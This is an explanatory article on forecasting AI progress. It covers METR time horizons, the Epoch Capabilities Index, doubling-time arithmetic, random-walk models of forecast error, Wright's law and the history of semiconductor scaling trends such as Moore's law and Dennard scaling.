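# Forecasting whether AI hardware and capability trends will continue or slow down

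## What is being forecast, and what counts as a slowdown

Forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) usually start from a series of past measurements. Forecasters who extrapolate the trend assume that the series will keep growing as it has so far, while sceptics look for the point where its growth will slow. Both must first decide what they are measuring, because chips, computing power and the abilities of AI models follow separate trends. They must also define "slowing down", which has several meanings even for a single trend.

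Some of the series describe hardware and its use. Transistor density is the number of transistors per unit of chip area. Price-performance is the number of computing operations per second that a dollar of hardware buys. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) cites an estimate by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez that training compute doubled about every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018.

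Other series describe what the finished models can do. Benchmark accuracy is the share of a fixed set of questions or tasks that a model gets right. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), maintained by the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score per model. The time horizon is the length of task that a model completes with a stated probability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. It comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models.

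### Doubling times

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. If it starts at y₀ and doubles every d days, its value after t days is

y = y₀ · 2^(t/d).

Taking logarithms of both sides gives log y = log y₀ + (t/d) · log 2, which is a straight line in t whose slope depends only on the doubling time d. Exponential growth therefore looks straight on a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, where equal distances stand for equal multiples. The journalist Lee (2026) notes in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's widely shared chart of time horizons has such an axis. A steady climb on that chart means that horizons are multiplying.

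Setting t to 365 gives the growth factor per year, 2^(365/d). Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon at the frontier, meaning the best result that any developer has achieved up to a given date, doubled every 207 days between 2019 and early 2025. That is about 3.4x a year. With a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) arrived at 131 days for models released since 2023, or about 7x a year, and 89 days for models released since 2024, or about 17x. (Whether growth really sped up is a separate question, which needs a statistical test.)

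Comparing doubling times can understate how much growth rates differ. A doubling time of 89 days is a little less than half of 207 days, but it makes the yearly growth factor five times as large. After two years, the horizon has grown by a factor of about 12 on the slower trend and nearly 300 on the faster one.

The same arithmetic can be used to forecast a date from a trend's slope. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of coding agents, extends straight lines through the logarithms of METR's horizons until they reach 8 hours (a workday), 40 hours (a workweek), 167 hours (a work month) and 2,000 hours (a work year). A work year is 250 times as long as a workday, which is almost exactly eight doublings. These would take about four and a half years at 207 days per doubling, just under three years at 131 days and just under two years at 89 days.

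### Reading a time horizon off the curve

To measure a horizon, METR needs a human time for each task in its suite, most of which come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For the majority it pays skilled professionals to attempt the task and averages the times of those who succeed. It then has the AI model attempt each task several times, and fits a curve for the model's chance of success p on a task that takes a person the time t:

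p = σ(β(log h − log t)).

The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. Each model has two fitted parameters, h and β. When a task's human time t equals h, the input to σ is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer.

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 320 minutes in METR's table of January 2026, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. With natural logarithms, a ratio of five corresponds to β ≈ 0.86. If Claude Opus 4.5 had that slope, its chance of success would be 81% on a task that takes a person one hour, 50% on a task of 5 hours 20 minutes and 28% on a task of 16 hours. Its 80% horizon, the task length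 at which the curve passes through 80%, would be 64 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, likewise define the q-time horizon, for any probability q, as the human time at which the model's success curve passes through q. They also point out that the fit does not use release dates. The straight line on METR's chart is therefore an empirical result.

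A time horizon of five hours means that a model is expected to succeed about 50% of the time on tasks that take people five hours, not that it can work alone for five hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, and that the human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelance contractor. The 50% is an average across tasks, and success rates on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. For example, METR assigned GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

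A time horizon describes performance on a particular kind of work. METR regarded time horizons above 16 hours as unreliable on the task suite it used through most of 2026. In November it published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of press coverage, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found continued exponential improvement in some capabilities but weaker performance on tasks that call for judgment.

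### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI places models on one capability scale using benchmark scores, without timing any people. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) models the score of model m on benchmark b as σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b is a slope that reflects how widely the benchmark's questions vary in difficulty. METR's curve is also logistic, but METR measures difficulty by timing people, whereas Epoch AI estimates it from the scores. Models tested on several of the same benchmarks link the scale, so Epoch AI can compare two models that have no benchmark in common. The current index draws on Epoch AI's collection of 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, puts no maximum on the scale, and intends a rise from 100 to 110 to be as impressive as one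 from 140 to 150. Analysts therefore read a frontier that gains the same number of points each year as steady progress. This reading is consistent with exponential growth in time horizons, because five points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon when Epoch AI launched the index. However, the equal steps depend on the assumed logistic curve, and there is no outside unit to check them against.

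Percentage changes in an ECI score are meaningless because the index's zero point is arbitrary. A frontier that moves from 130 to 140 and then to 150 gains 7.7% and then 7.1%, but that drop in percentage is not a slowdown. The growth rate is measured in points per year for the ECI, and as a factor per year for time horizons and compute.

### Slowdown, plateau and the ceiling of a test

Unlike the ECI and the time horizon, accuracy has a ceiling, since no model can score above 100%. On a logistic curve, a small gain in capability raises accuracy by an amount proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the current score. The increase is largest at a score of 50%. The same gain adds about a third as much accuracy at 90% as it does at 50%, and about a twenty-fifth as much at 99%.

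Epoch AI's comparison of ECI scores with results on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, illustrates this. Between o1-preview and o1, two OpenAI models of late 2024, the ECI rose by 6 points and accuracy rose from 31% to 73%. Between o3 and GPT-5, the ECI again rose by nearly 6 points, but accuracy rose only from 84% to 87%. On the much harder FrontierMath problems, the score rose from 10% to 25% between o3 and GPT-5. The comparison is partly circular, because Epoch AI uses both benchmarks to compute the ECI. Researchers call a test saturated when all the best models score near the top and it no longer separates them.

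Someone who says that AI progress is slowing may therefore mean any of three things:

- a slowdown, which is a lasting fall in the rate of growth while the level still rises;
- a plateau, which is a period in which the level itself hardly rises;
- shrinking gains on a bounded test as scores approach 100%.

The invented numbers below show each of them occurring without the other two.

| Invented series | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | What occurs |
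|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon in hours, doubling yearly | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | None of the three |
| Horizon in hours, slower after year 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 9 | Slowdown |
| Horizon in hours, one flat year | 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 16 | Plateau |
| Test accuracy, capability rising evenly | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% | 99.8% | Shrinking gains |

In the slowdown row, the yearly growth factor drops from 2 to 1.5 and stays there. The horizon still gains 1, 2, 2 and then 3 hours, so a chart with a linear axis shows no slowdown, while on a logarithmic axis the line becomes less steep. In the plateau row, nothing improves for a year, and then the series returns to its old path, so growth over the four years still averages one doubling a year. During year 2, no one can tell from the series alone whether growth will resume or has stopped for good. The accuracy row assumes that a model's capability rises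 by an equal step every year, but its test score rises by 38, 38, 10 and then less than 2 percentage points.

The frontier has had at least one long flat stretch of this kind. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, OpenAI's GPT-4 held the top of the ECI for about a year after its release in March 2023. From February 2024 on, the lead changed 17 times, and the median time in the lead was about seven weeks.

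### Whose progress, and progress in what

A frontier series includes only record scores, so it never falls. It rises in steps, and how an analyst handles them affects how fast progress appears to be. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) prepares the same data in several ways. One version keeps only the models that beat all earlier ones, another keeps the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and a third carries the best score forward day by day. A further version draws straight lines between records, because more frequent releases can otherwise look like faster progress.

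A single developer's progress can differ considerably from the frontier's. Among the models in Epoch AI's comparison, Anthropic's best ECI score rose from 139.2 in February 2025, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to 140.6 in August, with Claude Opus 4.1, while new records from OpenAI and Google raised the frontier from 140.8 to 150.0. Anthropic's near-plateau may partly reflect the choice of measure. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September, did better on a coding benchmark than its general capability predicted, which they take as weak evidence that Anthropic optimises more heavily for code.

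Inputs and outputs can also diverge. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) divides its evidence into inputs to AI research (coding agents, data, human labour and compute) and outputs (improvements in model capabilities). Transistor density, price-performance and training compute are input measures, while the ECI, the time horizon and benchmark accuracy are output measures.

The installed stock of AI chips is a current example of an input whose growth may soon slow. Epoch AI estimated the combined capacity of all AI chips sold so far, and the Russian technology site iXBT reported the result in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold, doubling every 166 days. Measured in peak 8-bit operations, capacity grew only 2.6-fold, doubling every 265 days. The larger figure also accounts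 for memory and data transfer speed, where the newer chips had improved most.

Epoch AI expects growth in agent capacity to slow. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier. If additions keep growing 3.3-fold a year, growth in total capacity will gradually fall from 4.6-fold a year towards 3.3-fold. This would be a slowdown but far from a plateau, since capacity growing 3.3-fold a year still doubles every seven months.

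The effect of such a slowdown on capabilities depends on how developers use the chips and on algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Kwa and colleagues thought that limits on compute could slow the growth of time horizons and that better algorithms could partly offset this. Conversely, developers may keep multiplying their compute while each further gain in capability requires more of it.

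## Extrapolating an exponential and estimating the error

Extending a straight line on a logarithmic chart to a future date is easier than estimating how far the forecast is likely to miss. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived a formula for the likely error and tested it on the past costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to beer. None of the 53 is an AI model, but the method applies to any quantity that grows or shrinks exponentially.

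### A random walk with drift

Let y_t be the natural logarithm of a technology's cost or performance in year t. Farmer and Lafond assume that

y_t = y_{t−1} + μ + n_t.

Each year the logarithm of cost or performance changes by a fixed amount μ, the drift, plus a random shock n_t. The shocks come from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation K, the volatility. This process is called a random walk with drift. The drift is negative for a falling cost and positive for rising performance. Shocks are permanent because each year starts from where the previous year ended.

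A forecaster estimates the drift from the last m yearly changes by taking their average. The values in between cancel out, so the estimate depends only on the first and last points of the record:

μ̂ = (y_t − y_{t−m}) / m.

The estimate of K is the standard deviation of the same m changes around their average. To forecast τ years ahead, the forecaster takes the latest value and adds μ̂ once for each year. The variance of the forecast error is then

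K²(τ + τ²/m).

The first term, τ, comes from future shocks. One shock occurs in each of the τ years, and the variances of independent shocks add. No amount of past data reduces this part of the error.

The second term, τ²/m, comes from estimating the drift. The estimate μ̂ is an average of m past changes, so its error has variance K²/m. The forecast repeats that error in each of the τ future years, which multiplies the error by τ and its variance by τ². The two terms are equal when τ = m, so uncertainty about the drift is the larger source of error when the forecast covers more years than the past data.

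Since K is also an estimate, the error divided by its estimated standard deviation follows a Student t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. This has fatter tails than the normal distribution, and the difference is large when m is small.

The basic formula treats each year's shock as unrelated to the one before. In real cost series, a year of unusually fast progress tends to precede another. Farmer and Lafond allow for this by writing the yearly change as μ + v_t + θv_{t−1}, where v_t is a new shock with variance σ² and θ is the share of last year's shock that carries over. The volatility is now given by K² = (1 + θ²)σ². If the forecaster still uses the simple average as the drift, the error variance is σ²A*, with

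A* = −2θ + (1 + 2(m−1)θ/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m).

Setting θ to zero gives back the earlier formula. A positive θ widens the error range, because successive shocks reinforce each other more often than they cancel. With θ = 0.63, the value that best matched Farmer and Lafond's data, the variance of a long-range forecast nearly doubles.

### A worked example

Suppose a technology's performance has doubled every 2.5 years for 15 years, with a volatility of 0.15, meaning that growth in a typical year departs from the trend by about 15%. The median forecast is then 4x today's level after five years and 16x after ten.

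With independent shocks, the error variance after five years is 0.15² × (5 + 25/15) = 0.15, so the standard deviation is 0.39. A 95% range from the Student t distribution extends 2.14 standard deviations to each side. On the original scale, this range runs from the median divided by 2.3 to the median multiplied by 2.3.

Many extrapolations instead treat the data as noise around a fixed line, y_t = y_0 + μt + e_t. Deviations from the line do not accumulate in this model, so a bad year has no effect on the next one. Sixteen yearly values produced by the random walk above would typically scatter around their best-fitting line with a standard deviation of about 0.16. An analyst who ran an ordinary regression on them would report a much narrower range from the same data:

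| Assumption about the past data | 95% range after 5 years (median 4x) | 95% range after 10 years (median 16x) |
|---|---|---|
| Noise around a fixed line | 2.6x to 6.2x | 9.8x to 26x |
| Random walk, independent shocks | 1.7x to 9.2x | 4.3x to 60x |
| Random walk, correlated shocks (θ = 0.63) | 1.4x to 12x | 2.8x to 93x |

After a flat year, a forecaster using the fixed line expects the technology to catch up at once, while one using the random walk expects growth to resume at its old pace from a lower level, without making up the lost year. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) fitted a fixed line to solar electricity costs from 1977 to 2009. Costs had recently risen above the line, so their forecast for the next year was sharply below the latest observed cost. They preferred the fixed line partly because its errors were more stable.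 Farmer and Lafond, working with similar data, found the random walk more accurate on average, especially at short horizons.

In this example, a flat year is weak evidence of a lasting slowdown. A year without growth requires a downward shock about 1.8 times the volatility, which has a 3% chance in any given year. But even if the drift never changed, nearly two in five 15-year records would contain at least one such year.

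### Hindcasts on 53 technologies

In a hindcast, researchers give a method only the data up to a past date and compare its forecasts with what followed. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies in chemicals, energy, computer hardware, household goods, food and DNA sequencing, mostly from the Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database. They dropped the 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant decline.

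For each of the remaining 53, they took every run of six consecutive years, which contains m = 5 changes, and used it to forecast every later year on record up to 20 years ahead. This produced 6,391 forecasts. Five changes is a very small sample, but a short window left more years for testing the forecasts.

The raw errors are hard to compare across technologies. The logarithm of transistor costs fell by 0.50 a year with a volatility of 0.24, whereas for milk both figures were about 0.02. Farmer and Lafond therefore divided each error by its series' estimated volatility and by a factor for the length of the forecast. If the model is right, the errors for every technology and horizon should follow the same Student t distribution. Because many of the forecasts overlapped in time and so were not independent, they judged the fit against thousands of simulated datasets with series of the same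 lengths.

The errors grew with the horizon roughly as τ + τ²/m predicts, but the version with independent shocks underestimated the mean squared error by about half. Averaging the correlations in the individual series gave θ = 0.25, and the tests rejected that value too, with p-values between 0.001 and 0.011. The model passed with θ = 0.63, but Farmer and Lafond had chosen this value to match the same errors. Still, a single value fitted 20 different horizons, which is some evidence for the model.

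Progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast at horizons beyond 11 years, though few of the series were long enough to test this. Farmer and Lafond could not establish that one value of θ suits every technology, and they suspected it does not.

Forecast errors shrank as the estimation window m grew from 4 to 16, roughly as they should if each technology's drift stays constant. Several series contain visible breaks in trend, and the measured errors include the effects of those breaks. For these technologies, the breaks were not frequent or large enough to make extrapolation useless.

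Farmer and Lafond forecast the price of solar modules from 33 past changes, with a drift of −0.10 and a volatility of 0.15. They estimated about a 5% chance that modules would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013.

### Wright's law

So far the only explanatory variable has been time. In 1936 Theodore Wright, who studied the manufacture of aircraft, proposed that costs depend on how much has been made. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed share every time cumulative production doubles:

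cost = B · x^(−w),

where x is the number of units ever produced and B and w are constants. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−w). For solar modules, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, estimated w at 0.38, which is a fall of 23% per doubling. The usual explanation is that manufacturers learn by doing. In this literature, "Moore's law" is the rival claim that the cost of a technology falls exponentially with time, a generalisation from computer chips.

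The two laws are hard to tell apart when production grows exponentially. If cumulative production grows as e^(gt), Wright's law implies that cost falls as e^(−wgt), which is Moore's law with a yearly decline rate of wg. The economist Devendra Sahal pointed this out in 1979. The solar data fit this relationship almost exactly. The logarithm of cumulative production grew by 0.318 a year, and multiplying that by a w of 0.38 gives 0.121, the same yearly decline as a fit against time.

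Cumulative production smooths out swings in yearly output, so those swings do little to distinguish the two laws. If production grows by about 10% a year on average, the growth rate of cumulative production fluctuates only about a fifth as much as that of yearly production.

Moore's law and Wright's law give different forecasts when production growth changes permanently. Suppose that the growth of cumulative solar production halved, from 0.318 to 0.159 a year. A forecaster using Moore's law would still expect module costs to fall 70% in ten years, while one using Wright's law would expect a fall of 45%. If production surged instead, Wright's law would predict the larger fall, so a government that believed it could try to cut costs by buying more modules. Lafond and colleagues caution that the correlation between cost and cumulative production is well established but the causal link is not.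 Lower prices also raise demand, so falling costs probably cause some of the growth in production.

AI forecasts have a similar ambiguity. Training compute and measured capabilities have both grown roughly exponentially, so it is hard to tell from past data alone whether capabilities depend on time or on compute. The distinction would matter if compute growth slowed.

### How the laws and the experts performed

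Nagy and colleagues compared six proposed laws, including Moore's and Wright's, on 62 technologies with records of 10 to 39 years. One law, which combined time and cumulative production, fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they removed it. They then fitted a statistical model to the 37,745 errors of the other five. Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. For all five, the square root of the logarithmic error started between 0.16 and 0.19 and grew by about 0.025 a year. The logarithms are base 10, so a typical forecast was off by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and about 3 after twenty. The variation in error between technologies was about ten times as large as the variation between laws.

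Lafond and colleagues repeated the comparison on 51 technologies using yearly changes, as Farmer and Lafond had done. Wright's law was only slightly more accurate. When one law overestimated a future cost, the other usually did too, and by a similar amount. The researchers gave Wright's law the true future production figures, which no real forecaster would have, so its small advantage might disappear if someone had to forecast production as well.

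Asking experts is the main alternative to extrapolation. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) reports that retrospective reviews have found many expert forecasts inaccurate and seriously overconfident, with actual values too often falling outside the stated ranges. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) tests past expert forecasts and model-based forecasts from the same period against the observed 2019 costs of six energy technologies. The model-based forecasts used four methods based on Moore's or Wright's law.

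*Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary published by the Italian climate research centre CMCC, reports that the models' median forecasts were closer than the experts' to the actual cost for five of the six technologies. The models' ranges from the 5th to the 95th percentile were also much more likely to contain the actual cost. However, the median forecasts from both experts and models were too high for five of the six technologies.

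Six technologies over at most ten years are a small sample. They are also less independent than they look, because Meng and colleagues suspect that widespread policies and market changes sped up progress across the energy sector. Methods that assume a constant drift or learning rate will all err in the same direction when something changes many technologies at once.

### Which technologies have long records

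These results come from technologies that someone thought worth tracking for years. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten consecutive years of cost and production data. Technologies that failed early, or that manufacturers abandoned when costs stopped falling, rarely have that much data. Lafond and colleagues mostly used learning curves that other researchers had already published, and they warn of a strong sample bias.

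Farmer and Lafond's selection step adds another problem. They dropped 13 technologies, including nuclear electricity (whose costs rose), crude oil, petrol and cane sugar. Dropping them makes sense in a study of improving technologies, but the significance test used each technology's complete record, including the years that the hindcasts were meant to predict. A forecaster at the time could not have run that test. A technology whose costs fell for ten years and then climbed back would probably fail it, so the sample would exclude one of the worst failures of extrapolation.

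Farmer and Lafond checked that their results hold when they remove half of the technologies at random, which shows that a few unusual cases do not drive the results. But this check cannot correct for failures that were never in the database, so the measured errors are probably too small for a technology picked before anyone knows whether it will keep improving.

AI series can have the same bias. METR published its time horizon series in 2025, after several years of rapid progress, and the earliest models in it date from 2019. If AI had stalled in 2020, fewer people would now be extrapolating its trends.

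### A series only a few years long

A short record makes the estimate of the drift much less certain. In the worked example, which forecasts 5 years ahead from a 15-year record, uncertainty about the drift accounts for a quarter of the error variance. With a 3-year record, it accounts for more than 60%.

AI developers release many models a year, so a three-year series may contain dozens of points. In the random walk, these extra points do not improve the estimate of the drift, which depends only on the first and last values and the time between them. Monthly data have twelve times as many changes as yearly data, but each change has a twelfth of the variance and the forecast covers twelve times as many steps, so the error variance is the same. More frequent data do improve the estimate of K, which narrows the forecast range. For a technology with a three-year record and the same drift and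 volatility as before, the 95% range after five years is 1.3x to 12x with monthly data and 0.4x to 42x with three yearly changes.

The same formula shows how much discarding old data increases the forecast error. An analyst who thinks that METR's trend changed in 2024 has a reason to use only the models released since then. But estimating the drift from a two-year record doubles the error variance of a two-year forecast, compared with knowing the drift exactly. With a seven-year record, the increase is less than 30%.

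Measurement errors also matter more when the record is short. If Claude Opus 4.5 is the last point in a record and its true time horizon is 729 minutes, the top of METR's confidence interval, instead of 320, the yearly growth factor rises by 32% for a 3-year record but by only 6% for a 15-year record. Fitting a line through many models reduces the effect of an error in any one of them, but it does not remove an error that affects all the recent models, such as one caused by a shortage of long tasks.

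Farmer and Lafond also found that faster-improving technologies were more volatile, with volatility roughly equal to 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly drift. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) lists this link among the known regularities of technological change. The 207-day doubling time of METR's horizons is a drift of about 1.2 a year, faster than anything in Farmer and Lafond's sample. If their relation held at that speed, volatility would be about 0.95, and even a one-year forecast from a six-year record would have a 95% range of 0.45 to 25 times the current horizon.

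Unlike a random walk with symmetric shocks, a frontier series rises in steps and never falls, so it cannot reach the lower end of that range. The relation between drift and volatility, estimated mostly from the costs of physical products, may therefore not hold for AI capabilities. An analyst could estimate volatility from the AI series itself, but there is no large set of finished AI series to check the resulting error bars against. The available series also share many of the same models and the same few developers, so pooling them would add less information than pooling series for unrelated products such as transistors and milk.

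Forecasters of young energy technologies have similar trouble. *The structure of technological learning*, a paper on equipment that makes hydrogen from water, shows that reasonable forms of the learning model give materially different cost projections even with the same learning rate. Forecasters can partly remedy this by borrowing a range of rates from older technologies. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes how Sievert and colleagues asked experts to rate how complex and customised a technology's components were, rather than to guess future costs, and then applied the past learning rates of similar technologies. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrating solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%. To do the same for AI, forecasters would first have to agree on which older technologies it resembles.

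## How semiconductor trends were extrapolated and which ones broke

Computer chips have one of the longest records of exponential improvement that AI forecasters can use for comparison. The number of transistors on a chip has grown for six decades. Clock speed, which most buyers once used to judge processors, stopped climbing in the mid-2000s, although the industry had forecast many more years of growth.

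### Moore's five points

The best-known chip forecast came from Gordon Moore, then research director at Fairchild Semiconductor. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), he observed that the number of components on the most economical chips had roughly doubled every year. He expected this to continue for at least ten years, raising the number from 50 in 1965 to 65,000 in 1975.

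According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, Moore drew his line through five points covering 1959 to 1964. That is very little data for a ten-year forecast. In Farmer and Lafond's formula, uncertainty about the drift (the average rate of change) accounts for two thirds of the error variance of a ten-year forecast based on five years of data.

Moore forecast the number of components per chip at which the cost per component is lowest. Putting more components on a chip spreads the cost of the silicon and the package over more of them. Beyond a certain number, so many chips come out faulty that the cost per component rises again. As manufacturing improved, the lowest-cost number rose.

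He also checked whether such a chip was feasible. Manufacturers could already space components closely enough to fit 65,000 into a quarter of a square inch. He saw no fundamental obstacle to making nearly every chip work, and he argued that heat would not be a problem because every component on a flat chip is close to a surface that can be cooled.

Moore projected ten doublings in ten years. The Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips* counts nine, so his forecast was off by about a factor of two. Moore did not claim much precision for it. The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore* quotes him later saying that he was only trying to show that the technology had a future.

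### The revision of 1975

Ten years later Moore, by then at Intel, examined the growth since the first planar transistor of 1959 in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975). Doubling every year over that period gives a factor of about 65,000. He measured how much of the growth came from larger chips and how much from finer lines, and attributed the rest to better circuit and device design.

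| Source of growth, 1959–1975 | Factor | Doublings | What Moore expected next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | about 20 | 4.3 | No change in the trend |
| Finer lines and spacing | about 32 | 5.0 | No change in the trend |
| Circuit and device design | about 100 | 6.7 | At most another factor of 4 |

Early chips used much of their area to isolate and connect the components. By 1975 designers had removed most of this waste. The newest memory chip in Moore's data had no electrical contacts inside its array and packed its electrodes as closely as the manufacturing process allowed. Design had contributed more than either of the other sources of growth, so losing it had to slow overall growth. Moore suggested a doubling about every two years by the end of the decade. His own figures give a slightly faster rate of one doubling every 1.7 years, since the first two rows add up to 9.3 doublings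 in 16 years.

The Computer History Museum gives another reason for the revision: microprocessors, which are less dense than memory chips, were becoming a larger part of the data. Moore's paper attributes the revision to the limit to design. Mollick's (2006) history of Moore's law uses the same three sources and notes that larger chips are more likely to contain a flaw that ruins them.

This forecast predicted a slowdown while total complexity was still following its old trend, so an analyst who had only that curve could not have made it.

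### Dennard scaling

Smaller transistors also made chips faster, and for about thirty years they did so without making the chips hotter. Moore noted in 1965 that shrinking a circuit allows it to run faster at the same power per unit area, and Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM explained why in 1974.

A chip uses most of its power charging and discharging small capacitances. Each transistor uses power in proportion to

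C · V² · f,

where C is the capacitance it has to charge, V is the supply voltage and f is the clock speed, the number of cycles per second. Suppose a manufacturer shrinks every dimension to 0.7 of its former size. Twice as many transistors now fit into the same area. Each has 0.7 times the capacitance, and it can switch 1.4 times as fast. What happens to the heat depends on the voltage.

| One generation of shrinking | Voltage also falls to 0.7 | Voltage stays the same |
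|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit area | ×2 | ×2 |
| Capacitance per transistor (C) | ×0.7 | ×0.7 |
| Energy per switch (C · V²) | ×0.35 | ×0.7 |
| Clock speed (f) | ×1.4 | ×1.4 |
| Power per transistor | ×0.5 | ×1 |
| Power per unit area | ×1 | ×2 |

The middle column shows Dennard scaling. Power per transistor halves while the number of transistors doubles, so heat per unit area stays the same. If the voltage cannot fall, the same shrink doubles the heat.

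Leakage current kept the supply voltage from falling. A transistor is a switch that turns on when the voltage on its gate passes a threshold. Below the threshold, some current still flows. In an ideal transistor at room temperature, this current drops by a factor of ten for every 60 millivolts the gate voltage falls. The 60-millivolt figure depends on temperature, not size, so shrinking the transistor does not improve it. To run at a lower supply voltage without losing speed, a transistor needs a lower threshold, and each 60 millivolts taken off the threshold multiplies the leakage by ten. Gate insulators had also become so thin that electrons tunnelled through them.

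*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reports estimates that leakage power was about 0.01% of switching power when transistors measured 1 micrometre, and about 10% at 100 nanometres. Manufacturers reached that size in the early 2000s, and by the middle of the decade they had largely stopped lowering the supply voltage, which was then around 1 volt. It is now about 0.7 volts. The paper cites one estimate that the practical minimum is 0.5 volts, 0.2 to keep leakage acceptable and 0.3 to deliver enough current.

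### The clock speeds that never came

In December 2000 Intel announced an experimental transistor and said it would lead within five to ten years to processors with more than 400 million transistors running at 10 gigahertz (GHz). By 2008 Intel was selling processors with that many transistors, but they ran at about 3 GHz. Its fastest Pentium 4 had reached 3.8 GHz in 2004, and Intel cancelled a 4 GHz version that year.

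The industry's joint roadmap was further off. Its 2001 edition projected clock speeds of about 6.7 GHz for 2007, 11.5 GHz for 2010 and nearly 29 GHz for 2016. Desktop processors in 2016 ran at about 4 GHz, about a seventh of the projection. Some desktop processors now exceed 5 GHz in short bursts, and Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2022, runs at 1.83 GHz.

Chipmakers used the additional transistors to add processor cores that work in parallel. This helped programs with many calculations that could run at the same time, such as graphics and neural networks. Programs that had to run one step at a time gained much less, so whether computing slowed down in the mid-2000s depended on the program.

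Improvement in energy efficiency also slowed but did not stop. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the number of operations per unit of energy doubled every 1.5 years from 1946 to 2000 and every 2.7 years after that, so yearly growth fell from about 59% to 29%.

### The roadmap as a target

The roadmap that contained these clock speeds was also a plan. American chipmakers published the first one in the early 1990s, and it became international at the end of the decade. Each new generation of chips requires new lithography machines, light-sensitive coatings, measuring tools and design software, usually from different companies. A supplier that finishes early earns little until the others are ready. With a shared timetable, each supplier knew what to have ready and when, and the roadmap's tables marked the requirements nobody yet knew how to meet. Intel's *Press Kit* calls Moore's extrapolation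 a guiding principle for the industry. The Computer History Museum's *2015* describes it as self-fulfilling and says Moore first meant it to encourage customers to adopt advanced chips.

If companies that fall behind the industry's timetable spend more to catch up, while companies ahead of it have less reason to hurry, deviations from the trend tend to disappear. A forecaster who estimates volatility from the past record will then get narrow error bars. But the trend is steady partly because spending rises whenever progress gets harder. This can last until companies decide that keeping up costs too much, and past deviations from the trend give little warning that they will.

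Coordination only partly explains why transistor density kept rising. Clock speeds were on the same roadmap as transistor dimensions, and Intel had strong commercial reasons to raise them, but they stopped rising anyway. Density kept rising because engineers also had workable ways to increase it.

The names of manufacturing processes are another reason for caution, because a company can launch new names on schedule while its transistors shrink more slowly than the names suggest. A "3-nanometre" process would once have had a feature of about that size, but Ho and colleagues give the distance between neighbouring gates in such a process as 48 nanometres. The 2022 edition of the roadmap's successor projects that this distance will fall only to 38 nanometres by 2037. Schedules have slipped as well, as when Intel's 10-nanometre process arrived years late.

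### Predictions that shrinking would end

Engineers have predicted the end of Moore's law many times, usually by naming a specific physical obstacle. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* (Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu, 2022) collects several of these predictions. The table also includes the early roadmap's forecast about leakage, which Ho and colleagues describe.

| Date | Predicted limit | What happened |
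|---|---|---|
| 2000 | The insulating oxide under the gate cannot be thinner than about 1.3 nm | Correct for silicon dioxide. Intel switched to a hafnium-based insulator in 2007, which could be physically thicker |
| Early 2000s | Thermal noise will cause too many errors as voltages fall; the physicist Laszlo Kish expected a possible break within six to eight years | Thermal noise is real, but voltages stopped falling first |
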